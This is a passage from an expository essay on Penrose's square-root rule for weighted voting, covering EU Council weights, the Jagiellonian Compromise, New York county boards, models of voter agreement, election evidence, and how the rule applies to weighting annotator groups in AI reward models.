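| E | 1 | 24.9 | 3 | 74.8 |

With population weights, a citizen of A has 3.7 times the power of a citizen of E. Square-root weights reduce the largest gap to 1.5 times, and citizens of D now have the least power. D has 1.5 times E's weight, but the two groups are decisive equally often because no combination of the other groups' votes wins with D's support but loses with E's.

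No other weights would remove the gap either. For exact equality, the counts would have to be in the ratio 6 : 5 : 4 : 3 : 2. Since no count can exceed 16, they would have to be either those five numbers or their doubles. They can't be 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, because under any single decision rule the five counts are either all odd or all even. They can't be the doubles either, because those add up to 40, and five groups' counts can add up to at most 30, when all groups are equal.

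The gap between weight and power can be much larger than this. From 1958 to 1972 the Council of the European Economic Community gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, and a decision needed 12. Luxembourg had a quarter of Germany's votes with a two-hundredth of its population, but its vote could never change the outcome. It would have mattered only if the other countries' votes in favor totaled 11, and that was impossible because those countries all had even numbers of votes.

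Penrose believed that such problems fade as an assembly grows. In 1952 he gave an approximation for simple majority, which Lindner and Machover (2003) examine in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*:

ψ ≈ w × √(2 / (π × sum of all squared weights))

Here w is the group's own weight. The square root is the same for every group, so power is proportional to weight. Lindner and Machover prove this for some kinds of assembly as the number of members grows without limit, but they also give a case in which it fails. Suppose one member has a small weight and all the others share the same larger weight. If the number of large members is odd, the small member never affects the outcome. If it is even, the small member has as much power as each of the others. This alternation continues however many members join. They regard such cases as contrived, and they found power close to weight in assemblies the size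 of the European Union's Council. Five groups are far too few for the approximation to be reliable.

### The quota in the Jagiellonian Compromise

An assembly can also bring power closer to weight by changing the quota, the share of the total weight that a proposal needs to pass. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, applied this in a plan for the Council of the EU, which was about to grow to 25 members. Each government would have votes in proportion to the square root of its country's population, and a proposal would need 62 per cent of the votes to pass. The plan became known as the Jagiellonian Compromise, after their university in Kraków.

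They found the 62 per cent by computer, by calculating every country's share of the power at different quotas. As the quota rises, large countries lose power and small ones gain it, and near 62 per cent all the shares matched the weights almost exactly. Germany would have had 10.37 per cent of the votes and 10.36 per cent of the power, and Malta 0.72 per cent of both. Later they derived a formula for M countries with populations N₁ to N_M:

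quota = ½ × (1 + √(N₁ + … + N_M) / (√N₁ + … + √N_M))

With populations measured in millions, the square root of the 25 members' total population is 21.3 and the sum of the square roots of their separate populations is 87.7, which gives a quota of about 62 per cent.

If each country independently votes yes or no with equal probability, the countries voting yes hold half of the total weight on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far the yes weight typically is from that average, is half the square root of the sum of squared weights. With square-root weights, the squared weights are the populations, so the formula puts the quota exactly one standard deviation above half of the total weight.

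A large country's own vote accounts for much of this variation, so the other countries' votes bunch more tightly around half without it. Under simple majority, this makes a close result more likely, and the large country is decisive more often than its weight suggests. Under a very high quota it is decisive less often, because the others' votes come near the quota less often. The two effects roughly cancel when the quota is one standard deviation above half.

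The quota also determines how often proposals pass. If vote totals are normally distributed, they exceed a quota set one standard deviation above the average 15.9 per cent of the time. Życzkowski and Słomczyński calculated that, for the 25 members, a proposal would pass under 16.6 per cent of all possible voting patterns. The figure would have been 3.6 per cent under the 2001 Treaty of Nice and 22.5 per cent under the draft European Constitution.

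As more countries join, the best quota falls towards 50 per cent. In 2011 Życzkowski and Słomczyński averaged their formula over random populations and obtained a simpler version, ½ + 1/√(πM), which depends only on the number of members, M. For 27 members it gives 60.9 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent from the original formula with the real populations.

Both formulas assume that there are enough countries for the total to follow a bell curve. For groups A to E, the full formula gives 73.7 per cent, or 15 of the 20 votes. The groups are then decisive in 6, 4, 4, 2 and 2 patterns, and the most powerful citizens have 1.5 times the power of the least powerful. A also gains a veto, because the other groups have only 14 votes. The simpler formula gives 75.2 per cent, or 16 votes, and the ratio rises to 2. A quota of 13 votes does better than either, with the groups decisive in 8, 6, 4, 4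 and 2 patterns and a ratio of 1.33. With so few groups, it is easy to check every possible quota and choose the best.

### Poland's campaign for square-root votes

The Jagiellonian Compromise soon became part of a political dispute. The Treaty of Nice had given Poland 27 votes in the Council and Germany 29, although Germany had more than twice as many people. The draft Constitution of 2003 replaced these votes with a double majority, which required the support of most member states, representing 60 per cent of the population. The table uses Życzkowski and Słomczyński's figures for four of the 25 members.

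| Country | Share of population | Share of power, Nice | Share of power, 2003 draft Constitution | Share of power, Jagiellonian Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.19% | 8.56% | 13.36% | 10.36% |
| Poland | 8.42% | 8.12% | 6.74% | 7.06% |
| Czech Republic | 2.25% | 3.91% | 2.85% | 3.64% |
| Malta | 0.09% | 1.00% | 1.64% | 0.72% |

The draft shifted power from mid-sized countries to the largest and smallest. For Poland, the square-root rule was worse than Nice but better than the double majority, and it gave Germany a much smaller share than the draft did.

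Sweden had proposed something similar in 2000. According to *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008), about 50 scientists supported the Jagiellonian Compromise in an open letter to EU governments in 2004. The Polish government accepted the double majority that year. French and Dutch voters then rejected the Constitution, and when governments returned to the text in 2007, a new Polish government asked for square-root votes. The Irish Times' *Poland may block treaty talks over voting reform* reported that the prime minister, Jarosław Kaczyński, said his country was willing "to die" for them.

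His arguments went beyond equal influence for every citizen. Before the June summit in Brussels, he suggested that votes in the EU could make up for the millions of Poles whom Germany had killed in the 1940s, and his twin brother Lech, the president, raised the idea again at the leaders' dinner. Rettman's *Poolse tweeling beschuldigd van slechte smaak in Brussel* describes the resentment this caused among other governments. After 36 hours of talks, Poland dropped the square root.

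The governments kept the double majority they had agreed in 2004, which required 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. The summit's conclusions did not mention the square root, but they gave Poland time by keeping the Nice rules in force until 1 November 2014 and letting any member ask the Council to use them for decisions up to 31 March 2017. Poland also obtained a provision that allowed countries just short of a blocking minority to delay a decision. The two sides soon disagreed about how long the delay could last. Deutsche Welle's *Poland Does it Again* reported that Warsaw expected up to two years, while EU officials expected a delay only until the next summit.

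In *Stranger than fiction*, the economist Baldwin (2007) called the deal a victory for Poland because he expected that governments would never switch to the double majority. They switched on schedule in 2014, so the square-root rule has never governed the Council's votes. It lost to a rule that the largest states preferred, and this outcome is little evidence for or against Penrose's reasoning.

### Voting power in New York counties

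Some county governments in New York State use Penrose-Banzhaf power. Their boards have one supervisor from each town, and the supervisors' votes carry different weights because the towns differ in size. In 1967 the state's highest court ruled in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* that a representative's power to affect legislation must roughly match the constituency's share of the population. It required counties to prove the match with a computer analysis because weights alone were not enough.

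The court measured power as Penrose did, but it wanted each town's power to be proportional to its population, while Penrose wanted it to be proportional to the square root of the population. If residents vote at random and each supervisor follows the majority in their town, the court's rule gives residents twice the chance of changing the outcome when their town is four times as large. Felsenthal and Machover note that Banzhaf had in effect proved the square-root result in 1966 without stating it.

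The court's requirement can also produce strange weights. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (2026), by de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, describes weights that one of them calculated for Ontario County, whose board has 21 members. For decisions that need three quarters of the weight, the best match between power and population gave the town of Victor 26.5 per cent of the weight, although it has 14.1 per cent of the people. Any member with more than a quarter of the weight can block such a decision alone, so Victor received a veto, while the next largest member, with 12.6 per cent of the people, did not. Victor's calculated power was still almost exactly equal to its share of the population.

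This happens because the calculation assumes that each supervisor votes as if by tossing a fair coin, so the yes side hardly ever gets near three quarters of the weight. When it does, a large member's vote is decisive less often than its weight suggests, and the calculation has to give that member a lot of extra weight to bring its power up to the target. The International Monetary Fund is a more extreme case. Some of its decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has 17.5 per cent of the votes but only 6.5 per cent of the Penrose-Banzhaf power. Dennis Leech estimated that it would need 67.5 per cent of the votes to have 17.5 per cent of the power.

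As a remedy, de Raaij and colleagues propose assuming that each member votes yes with a probability equal to the quota, such as 75 per cent under a three-quarters rule. This makes close results common instead of rare. They prove that, for large assemblies with many different weights, power under this assumption approaches weight at every quota, and that no other fixed probability does this. A tiny member can still end up with a veto, but only with very particular combinations of weights.

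Their measure loses one advantage of the original. It can give the same member different powers under two quotas that let exactly the same combinations of members win, because the quota now also affects how people are assumed to vote. Ontario County's veto also shows that a member can have modest power by the usual Penrose-Banzhaf measure and still hold a right that the others would resent. That measure averages over all patterns of votes and does not single out the ability to block any proposal.

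### What the rule assumes

Penrose's argument for square-root weights assumes that each group casts a block vote, that a majority inside the group decides that vote, and that people vote independently of one another.

The square-root rule corrects for block voting, in which a country has to cast all its votes on one side, even if its 36 million citizens are split 19 million to 17 million. If each country's spokesman could divide its votes as its citizens are divided, and weights were proportional to population, the assembly's count would match a direct count of all citizens. Each citizen would then have the same influence, and square-root weights would favour people in small countries without justification.

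Penrose's rule assumes that each group decides by simple majority, and a citizen's chance of settling the group's position depends on that assumption. Among 101 people who decide by simple majority, a voter is decisive about 1 time in 13. If the group needs 67 votes to say yes, that falls to about 1 in 2,200. If a leader decides without asking anyone, the other members have no influence, whatever the group's weight. The EU's ministers fit the assumption only loosely, since a government may act against the majority of its citizens on a particular question.

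The square root follows from assuming that citizens vote independently. If everyone in a country always votes the same way, the margin grows in proportion to the population, and by Morriss's argument so should the weight. Penrose knew that random voting was unrealistic, but argued in 1952 that an elected representative's future decisions are hard to predict, so voting is closer to random than voters think. Życzkowski and Słomczyński add that the pattern of agreement between citizens varies from case to case and over time, so a rule meant to last should not depend on it.

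These arguments support treating yes and no as equally likely, but they don't justify assuming that votes are independent. Someone may have no idea whether Maltese voters will favour a proposal and still be confident that most of them will agree with each other. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested the random-voting model on American and European elections and rejected it, finding that the probability of a decisive vote fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, not 1/√N.

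## Why the right weight depends on agreement within groups

Penrose derived square-root weights by assuming that citizens vote independently. Kirsch (2007), in *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, gave a rule that doesn't need this assumption. Under this rule, the fair weight of a group's block vote is the average margin within the group, meaning the number of members who support the position its delegate votes for minus the number who oppose it. How fast that margin grows with population depends on how much the group's members tend to agree.

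### The expected majority

Morriss argues that a block vote represents only the margin behind it, because opponents cancel an equal number of supporters. The margin varies by proposal, and the weight must be set before anyone knows the split, so Kirsch uses the average margin over all proposals that might come up.

The proof compares two tallies. Let S be a group's yes votes minus its no votes. The popular tally, the result of a direct vote, is the sum of S over all groups. The council's tally adds a group's weight w if most of its members want yes and subtracts w if most want no. Kirsch calls weights fair if they minimize the average squared gap between the two tallies.

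Each group contributes an error to this gap. If its majority has a margin of |S| people and its weight is w, the error is |S| − w, in the direction of the majority. Kirsch assumes that a proposal and its opposite are equally likely to come up, and that people in different groups vote independently of each other. Errors in different groups then neither reinforce nor offset each other on average, so the average squared gap is the sum, over all groups, of

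average of (|S| − w)²

The fixed number with the smallest average squared distance from a varying quantity is that quantity's average. Therefore

fair weight = average of |S|

Population does not appear in this formula. It matters only because larger groups usually have larger margins.

### From the square root to population

Kirsch's first alternative to independent voting is a shared leaning, which he calls a collective bias. It could come from a church, a political ideology, a common economic interest or one person's control of the media. For each proposal, the group has a leaning z between −1 and 1. Given z, members vote independently, each voting yes with probability (1 + z)/2. If z is 0.1, the expected split is 55% yes to 45% no. The leaning varies by subject, so a Catholic country may have a strong common view on abortion and none on speed limits.

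In a group of N people with a shared leaning, the average margin is approximately

N × (average size of z)

and the error in this approximation is at most √N. If leanings are typically as strong in large groups as in small ones, the fair weight is therefore proportional to population, however weak the leaning is. With independent votes, z is always 0, and only the √N part remains.

The table applies this to groups A and E, which have 36 million and 4 million people. The leaning has a fixed size and is equally likely to favour yes or no.

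| Typical gap between the two sides due to the shared leaning | Average margin in A | Average margin in E | Fair weight of A relative to E | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent votes) | 4,800 | 1,600 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 points in both | 5,600 | 1,630 | 3.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 points in both | 36,000 | 4,030 | 8.9 | 1.00 |
| 10 points in both | 3,600,000 | 400,000 | 9.0 | 1.00 |
| 5.8 points in A, 10 in E | 2,080,000 | 400,000 | 5.2 | 0.75 |

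In groups of millions, a shared leaning that typically splits members 50.05 to 49.95 is enough to make the fair weights nearly proportional to population. Square-root weights are right for such groups only if the leaning is almost zero or weakens quickly enough as groups get larger.

Larger countries could well have weaker leanings, since they tend to be more diverse and a single church or party may have less influence. If the typical leaning is proportional to 1/Nᵇ, the fair weight is proportional to N¹⁻ᵇ for any b below one half and to √N for any b above it, so every exponent from one half to 1 is possible. In the last row of the table, b is one quarter. For the square root to be right when leanings are this strong, A's typical gap would have to be a third of E's.

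In Kirsch's other model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, there is no outside influence and people tend to vote as the rest of their group does. If M is the margin, the probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to

e^(βM² / 2N)

where β is the strength of the imitation. At β = 0 all patterns are equally likely, as in Penrose's calculation. As long as β is below 1, the average margin is √(2N/π) divided by √(1 − β), so imitation widens the margins but the exponent stays at one half. Above 1 the average margin is a fixed fraction C of the population, where C is the positive solution of C = tanh(βC), and the exponent is 1. At β = 0.9 the average margins in A and E are about 15,000 and 5,000 people. At β = 1.1 they are about 18 million and 2 million, because imitation now produces majorities of about three to one. A small change in how much people influence each other can therefore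 triple the weight A should have relative to E.

These comparisons assume that A and E are equally cohesive. If the average margin is 1 percentage point in A and 20 in E, that is 360,000 people in A and 800,000 in E, so the formula gives E more than twice A's weight even though E has a ninth as many people. The formula gives more weight to united groups, even when a government has imposed that unity by silencing its critics, so few people would accept it for setting each group's weight separately. It is easier to defend as a way to choose one exponent for all groups.

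### Weights that maximise total satisfaction

Kirsch's criterion compares tallies, but citizens care about which side wins. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, instead look for the voting rule that maximizes citizens' total expected utility, a measure of how much they gain or lose from a decision. They find that a country's weight should be the total gain its citizens can expect from a proposal, given that their delegate has voted for it. If everyone gains or loses the same amount, this weight is again the average margin.

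The council sees only the delegates' votes, so the best it can do is estimate from each vote how much that country's citizens want the proposal, then add up the estimates. A delegate whose votes have nothing to do with citizens' opinions provides no information, so Barberà and Jackson would give a large country with such a delegate less weight than a small, well-represented one. Their result, like Kirsch's, requires opinions in different countries to be independent. If French opinion helps predict Belgian opinion, the best rule is no longer a weighted vote, because what the council can infer from each country's vote depends on how the others voted.

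They illustrate the result with two countries of one person each and a third with three people. Each person is equally likely to be for or against a proposal. Under population weights of 1, 1 and 3, the third country decides everything. But the margin between its two sides averages only 1.5, so the best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, which let any two countries outvote the third. If each person counts as +1 when they get their way and −1 when they don't, the average total across all five people rises from 1.5 to 1.75. The number of voting patterns in which a minority wins falls from 6 to 2 out of 32.

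In this theory, the quota separately accounts for how much a change harms its opponents compared with how much it benefits its supporters. If the harm is typically g times the benefit, the best quota is g/(g + 1) of the total weight. The Treaty of Nice required 73.9 per cent of the votes, which would be right if losses were roughly three times as large as gains. The European Constitution's 65 per cent quota corresponds to a ratio of 1.86. The Jagiellonian Compromise uses a 62 per cent quota to make voting power match weight, so quotas of similar size can have unrelated justifications.

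To connect weights to population, Barberà and Jackson divide each country into equal blocks, such as farmers or union members. People in the same block always agree, and different blocks' opinions are independent. If blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, and the weights approach proportionality to the square root of population as the number of blocks grows. If every country has the same number of blocks, weights are proportional to population. With blocks of a million people, A has 36 blocks and E has 4, so A's weight should be 3.2 times E's. If both have the same number of blocks, A's weight should be 9 times E's. If A has 12 blocks of 3 million and E has 4 blocks of 1 million, it should be 5.4 times E's.

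Barberà and Jackson compared both versions with the Nice votes for 27 countries. Weights based on blocks of a million people accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the votes, and population weights for 81 per cent. An earlier draft, Barberà and Jackson (2003), *On the Weights of Nations*, lists the weights, scaled to match the treaty as closely as possible. Germany, which had 29 votes, would have 33.4 with million-person blocks and 48.3 with population weights. Malta, which had 3, would have 1.8 and 0.2 respectively. The close fit of the block weights shows that the governments had negotiated something close to a square-root rule, but it is not evidence that Europeans' opinions come in blocks of a million.

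Testing that requires data on opinions. In a 2004 working paper, Barberà and Jackson also derived weights from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, but they called this analysis preliminary and left it out of the published article. In the article, they suggest that the truth lies between their two versions, because Luxembourg and Malta surely have more than one block each but fewer than the largest countries. That points to an exponent below 1, though perhaps not as low as one half.

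Maximising total satisfaction does not make everyone equally satisfied. When every country has the same number of blocks and weights follow population, people in larger countries get their way more often than people in smaller ones. Penrose wanted each citizen to have the same chance of changing the result. That aim and maximising total satisfaction lead to the same weights when people vote independently, but can lead to different weights when they don't.

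### The cost of the wrong exponent

Since nobody knows exactly how much people in a group agree, it matters how much harm a wrong exponent does. Kikuchi (2022), in *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations*, provides a way to rank any two sets of weights. He measures welfare by the number of people who like a decision minus the number who don't, and ranks one set above another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of welfare. For councils with many groups whose margins, as a percentage of population, vary in the same way, this ranking depends on a single number, the cosine between the weights w and the populations p:

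cosine = sum of (w × p) / √(sum of w² × sum of p²)

It equals 1 if weights are proportional to population p and falls as they depart from that proportion. If people vote independently and groups cast block votes, the same holds with √p in place of p, so square-root weights are best.

Kikuchi also derives the probability that a decision goes against the majority of all citizens. The table applies his formulas to a large union with equal numbers of groups of 36, 25, 16, 9 and 4 million citizens. In the columns with a shared leaning, every value of z from −1 to 1 is equally likely. In the last column, each group splits its weight between yes and no in proportion to its members' votes.

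| Weights | Cosine with population | Majority overruled: block votes, shared leaning | Majority overruled: block votes, independent people | Majority overruled: divided votes, shared leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.000 | 16.7% | 21.7% | 0% |
| Square root | 0.973 | 18.1% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
| Equal | 0.844 | 23.9% | 22.9% | 18.0% |

Under block voting, choosing wrongly between population and square-root weights makes little difference. Using the square root when leanings are shared adds 1.4 percentage points to the chance of overruling the majority, and using population when people are independent adds 1.1. Dividing the votes makes a much larger difference. When leanings are shared, even square-root weights with divided votes do better than the best weights with block votes.

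The choice of weights still affects who gets their way. Square-root weights more than double E's share of the weight in a council of five, and an average over the whole union does not show the effect on E.

### What election results show

The random-voting model has a consequence that anyone can check: elections should be much closer in large places than in small ones. The typical gap between two parties, as a percentage of the vote, should shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. Gelman and colleagues tested this on six kinds of election:

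- US presidential votes by state, 1960 to 2000
- lower houses of US state legislatures, 1984 to 1990
- US state senates, 1984 to 1990
- the US House of Representatives, 1896 to 1992
- the US Senate, 1988 to 1996
- European national elections, 1950 to 1998

Outside the presidential data, they left out elections in which the loser received less than 10 per cent of the vote.

For each set they plotted the gap against the number of voters and fitted a flexible curve with no fixed formula, a curve of the form c/√n, and a curve of the form c × nᵏ, with k estimated from the data. Under random voting, k would be −0.5, and k = 0 would mean that size makes no difference. For the presidential votes, k was −0.16. It was also closer to 0 than to −0.5 in the other five sets, and Gelman and colleagues summarise k for the whole collection as roughly −0.1.

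Agreement within a group affects how often one vote is decisive. If a group's vote share varies over a range of several percentage points regardless of the group's size, a larger group has more possible totals within that range, so an exact tie is proportionately less likely. If the share varies around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance of a decisive vote is about 1 in 500,000 in E and 1 in 4.5 million in A. With independent votes, it would be about 1 in 2,500 in E and 1 in 7,500 in A. If k is −0.1, the chance falls in proportion to n^−0.9, slightly more slowly than 1/n.

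As a check, they used a model that forecast presidential elections state by state from information available two months before the vote. Its forecasts for each state were typically off by about 3.5 per cent. The estimated chance of a decisive vote hardly varied with the size of the state, though it was slightly higher in the smallest states because every state has at least three electoral votes.

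To find the cause, Gelman and colleagues ran a simulation. They took the presidential votes in each of the 435 congressional districts, removed the national swing for each year, and assigned the districts to states at random. Neighbouring districts in a real state tend to move together, and the random assignment removed that connection. The fitted k for the artificial states was −0.494, almost exactly Penrose's value. Penrose's mathematics is therefore sound, but actual voters share local, regional and national swings. In 2000 California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. If it behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would vary only about a sixth as much as Vermont's, but the uncertainty about large states is not noticeably smaller.

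Gelman and colleagues conclude that weights proportional to population are "basically fair". The data suggest an exponent of about 0.9, which would give A 7.2 times the weight of E, but Gelman and colleagues don't recommend it because population weights are close to it and easier to explain. The presidential elections alone suggest an exponent of 0.84, which would give A 6.3 times the weight of E. Kirsch's rule gives the same exponents, since the average margin is n multiplied by the typical percentage gap.

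The evidence is limited because all six sets are contests between parties, and a group's opinion on a fisheries quota or a trade rule may divide differently from its vote for a government. Kirsch's model and Barberà and Jackson's both assume that groups are independent, but national swings make states move together. The conclusion that population weights equalise influence also requires a group's chance of being decisive to be proportional to its weight. This proportionality held to within 10 per cent for every state in the Electoral College, but it fails for a council of five.

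### Should a constitution ignore the data?

Felsenthal and Machover defend random voting as a way to judge a constitution, whether or not it predicts real votes accurately. They want to assess the rules behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing whom they will favour. They argue that designers who don't know which citizens will agree with each other should treat every pattern of votes as equally likely. Dennis Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, reaches the same position by appealing to voters' rights. He argues that every combination of votes should count equally because each citizen is free to vote either way.

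Gelman and colleagues agree that weights should not depend on current politics. Voters in Utah and Massachusetts are far from the national centre and rarely decisive, but nobody proposes giving those states extra electoral votes for that reason. However, they point out that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. In a model with a shared leaning, every citizen has the same status and the same chance of voting yes, but neighbours tend to agree.

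Ignorance about a group doesn't by itself justify square-root weights either. Designers who know nothing about a group of three people could treat its eight patterns of votes as equally likely, which gives an average margin of 1.5. They could just as easily treat the four possible totals, from zero to three yes votes, as equally likely, which gives an average margin of 2. In large groups, the first choice leads to square-root weights and the second to population weights. Kirsch notes that the second choice treats every leaning as equally likely and corresponds to the Shapley-Shubik index, the main rival to the Penrose-Banzhaf measure.

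Suppose designers are 99 per cent sure that people vote independently, and allow a 1 per cent chance that groups typically split by a margin of 10 percentage points. The average margin is then about 40,700 in A and 5,600 in E, so A should have 7.3 times the weight of E, rather than the 3 times that the square root gives. The unlikely case accounts for most of each average because its margins are hundreds of times larger. Designers behind a veil of ignorance would therefore need to be nearly certain that people vote independently, or almost so, to justify the square root. They would have little basis for that belief, and election results contradict it.

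The veil does rule out other uses of data, such as giving Poland more weight than Spain because Poles agreed with each other more in a given decade. An exponent that applies to every group does not single anyone out, and the weak link between size and closeness appears in almost a century of House elections as well as in European elections. Random voting also remains useful for finding defects in the rules themselves. In the early Council, for example, Luxembourg's votes could never affect a decision.

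Kirsch prefers the square root for constitutions despite his own results. Like Życzkowski and Słomczyński, he argues that patterns of agreement change too quickly to guide a lasting rule, and he adds that the influence of churches, parties and unions is declining in modern societies. However, the exponent falls to one half only if shared leanings almost vanish or shrink quickly as population grows, and this decline is unlikely to be enough. Finally, he argues that protecting small countries from domination by large ones matters more than the reverse. This judgement about fairness can support extra weight for small countries however their citizens vote, but it doesn't show that the exponent should be one half.

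## The square-root rule applied to reward models

Penrose's square-root rule rests on three premises: each group casts a block vote, a majority within the group decides that vote, and members form their opinions independently. In AI training, whether the first two hold depends on how the developer combines the judgments within each group. The third depends on the annotators, and researchers can measure whether it holds.

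### Adding group mean rewards

With group mean rewards, the combined reward of a response is the weighted sum of the groups' means. If a group has weight w and N members, and one of them raises their score by a point, the group's mean rises by 1/N and the combined reward rises by

w / N

This is the per-person weight, so people have equal influence only if w is proportional to N. Square-root weights would let a person in E (4 million people) move the reward three times as much as a person in A (36 million).

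Penrose's criterion, the chance of changing the outcome, gives the same answer here. One person can reverse the order of X and Y only if the gap between their combined rewards is smaller than the change that person can make. Because that change is tiny, the chance of a reversal is proportional to its size, and therefore to w/N. This holds however strongly people's opinions are correlated. The square root came from the chance of an exact tie inside a group, and no such tie is needed when the developer adds means.

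A developer who still wants to favour small groups has to give a separate reason, and that reason would not support an exponent of one half over other exponents that also favour them.

The choice can change the result. Suppose A and B each prefer response X by 60 to 40 per cent, a margin of 20 points, while C, D and E each prefer response Y by 67.5 to 32.5 per cent, a margin of 35 points. Of the 90 million people, 46 million, or 51.1 per cent, prefer X. The table scores each person's preferred response as 1 and the other as 0.

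| Weights | X's lead over Y, group means | Winner, group means | Winner, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-proportional | +2.3 points | X | X |
| Square root | −4.8 points | Y | X |
| Group-equal | −13.0 points | Y | Y |

With group means, size-proportional weights pick X, as most people do, but Y wins if the exponent on group size is below about 0.82. With majority labels, square-root weights also pick X, because A and B are then counted as if their members were unanimous.

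Separately fitted reward models complicate the calculation, because a fitted reward is not a mean of scores. If a share p of a group prefers X, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the gap between the two rewards at ln(p / (1 − p)). One person's effect on that gap is proportional to

1 / (N × p × (1 − p))

which is 25 times as large in a group that splits 99 to 1 as in an evenly split group of the same size. Adding fitted group rewards therefore gives extra weight to near-unanimous groups. In the example, X still wins under size-proportional weights, but only by 0.04 of a reward point. A developer can avoid the distortion by turning each group's fitted gap back into a share of people before adding.

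### Majority labels as block votes

Penrose's first two premises hold if the developer reduces each group's judgments to a majority label and then combines the labels. They also hold if each group has its own reward model and the developer counts the response that model scores higher as the group's vote.

Kirsch's rule then applies, and a group's fair weight is the average margin between its two sides. Kirsch notes that developers of voting systems could estimate these margins from past votes. Annotation data allow a simpler estimate. If a share p of a group prefers X, two randomly chosen members agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Writing m for the gap between the two sides, this equals (1 + m²)/2. So if a is how often two members agree, averaged over many comparisons,

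typical gap ≈ √(2a − 1)

fair weight ≈ N × √(2a − 1)

The estimate is a root mean square, which is somewhat larger than the average gap, but the difference cancels if gaps vary in a similar way in every group.

If two members of the same group agree 55 per cent of the time in both A and E, the typical gap is 32 points in each, and A should have nine times E's weight. The square-root rule would be right if members agreed 51 per cent of the time in A and 59 per cent in E, which gives gaps of 14 and 42 points. It would also be right if judgments were fully independent, with agreement at exactly 50 per cent.

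A majority label doesn't record the size of a group's majority, and even well-chosen weights cannot restore that information. Suppose 51 per cent of the people in each of groups A and B prefer Y, while 80 per cent in each of groups C, D and E prefer X. Overall, 59 per cent of people prefer X.

| Weights | Majority labels | X's lead over Y, group means |
|---|---|---|
| Size-proportional | Y wins, 67.8 to 32.2 | +18.0 points |
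| Square root | Y wins, 55 to 45 | +25.9 points |
| Group-equal | X wins, 60 to 40 | +35.2 points |

A developer could try to repair the labels by giving each group a weight based on its margin in this comparison. A's weight would be 2 per cent of 36 million, or 0.72 million, and E's would be 60 per cent of 4 million, or 2.4 million, so X would win. But suppose that in the next comparison everyone in A prefers X and E prefers Y by 55 to 45. With the same weights, Y would win between these two groups, although 37.8 million of their 40 million people prefer X. A fixed weight can match only a group's average margin. Weighting group means by population preserves the actual margin in each comparison, so it is the better remedy whenever the developer has the individual judgments.

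A developer who has only the labels must estimate agreement from other data. Two papers on voting, *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (2025) and its companion *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025), do this for the model in which people imitate one another, and derive each group's best weight from the strength of the imitation.

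### Measured agreement among annotators

The most detailed figures come from *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), which measured agreement within and between demographic groups using Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 0 when raters agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In one dataset, 104 American raters judged whether each of 350 chatbot conversations was safe. Alpha was 0.187 among men, 0.160 among women, and between 0.145 and 0.215 within racial and ethnic groups. In the other dataset, about 4,300 people from eight world regions rated how offensive social media posts were, and alpha within regions ranged from 0.087 to 0.143.

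These figures are low, but not low enough to justify the square-root rule. For a two-way judgment, the typical gap within a group, measured from its usual answer, is roughly the square root of alpha. The gap is about 38 points in North America, the region with the most agreement, and 29 in East Asia's "Sinosphere", the region with the least. If the less united region had four times as many people, its fair weight would be 3.1 times the other's, an exponent of about 0.82, while the square-root rule would give it only twice the weight. These are the two most different regions, so most pairs would give exponents closer to 1, if region size mattered at all.

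Small samples can make a group look more united than it is. The safety data contained nine White men and nine Asian women. On average, 83.5 per cent of the White men chose their group's most popular answer, compared with 63.3 per cent of the Asian women. If these figures are treated as splits between two answers, the gaps are 67 and 27 points, so the formula would give White men two and a half times the weight of an equally large group of Asian women. But nine people tossing coins would produce an average majority of 64 per cent, so the women's 63.3 per cent may reflect no agreement.

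The figure for White men has a different problem. They marked conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe, and a general tendency to answer "safe" raises the share that agrees. Safety ratings don't satisfy Kirsch's assumption that a proposal and its opposite are equally likely, though comparisons between two responses do if the developer shuffles their order.

Other studies disagree about how much groups matter. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a dataset of tweets whose annotators had low overall agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure similar to alpha) of 0.25. A preliminary analysis found many demographic groups whose members agreed with each other but differed from the majority. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found no statistically significant difference in how much political groups agreed with the majority label. Average agreement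 was 0.42 for moderates, 0.40 for conservatives and 0.38 for liberals.

Country seems to explain only a little of people's preferences between chatbot answers in PRISM, the dataset from which Sana and colleagues drew their panels. *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* tested one general reward model on seven countries. The model predicted the preferred response 52 per cent of the time for Mexico and 64 per cent for South Africa, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Further training on each country's data raised average accuracy only from 58.6 to 62.1 per cent, and lowered it for South Africa. Much of the remaining error presumably comes from differences between individuals.

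*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) found a sharper contrast in PRISM. It inferred written principles from the choices of two groups, and each group's principles predicted the other's choices poorly. But the test used just 30 comparisons from one group and 80 from the other, selected because they involved models on which those groups had unusual opinions. The result shows that groups can differ but doesn't measure how much they differ on an ordinary prompt.

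*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who weight each annotator by how much that annotator agrees with the others, and argues that this amplifies majority views. It doesn't measure how common the practice is. Kirsch's formula doesn't justify this practice, because it weights a whole group by agreement among its members, to correct for a block vote. Weighting individuals by their agreement with the pool discounts dissent even when nothing needs correcting.

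### Groups that share opinions

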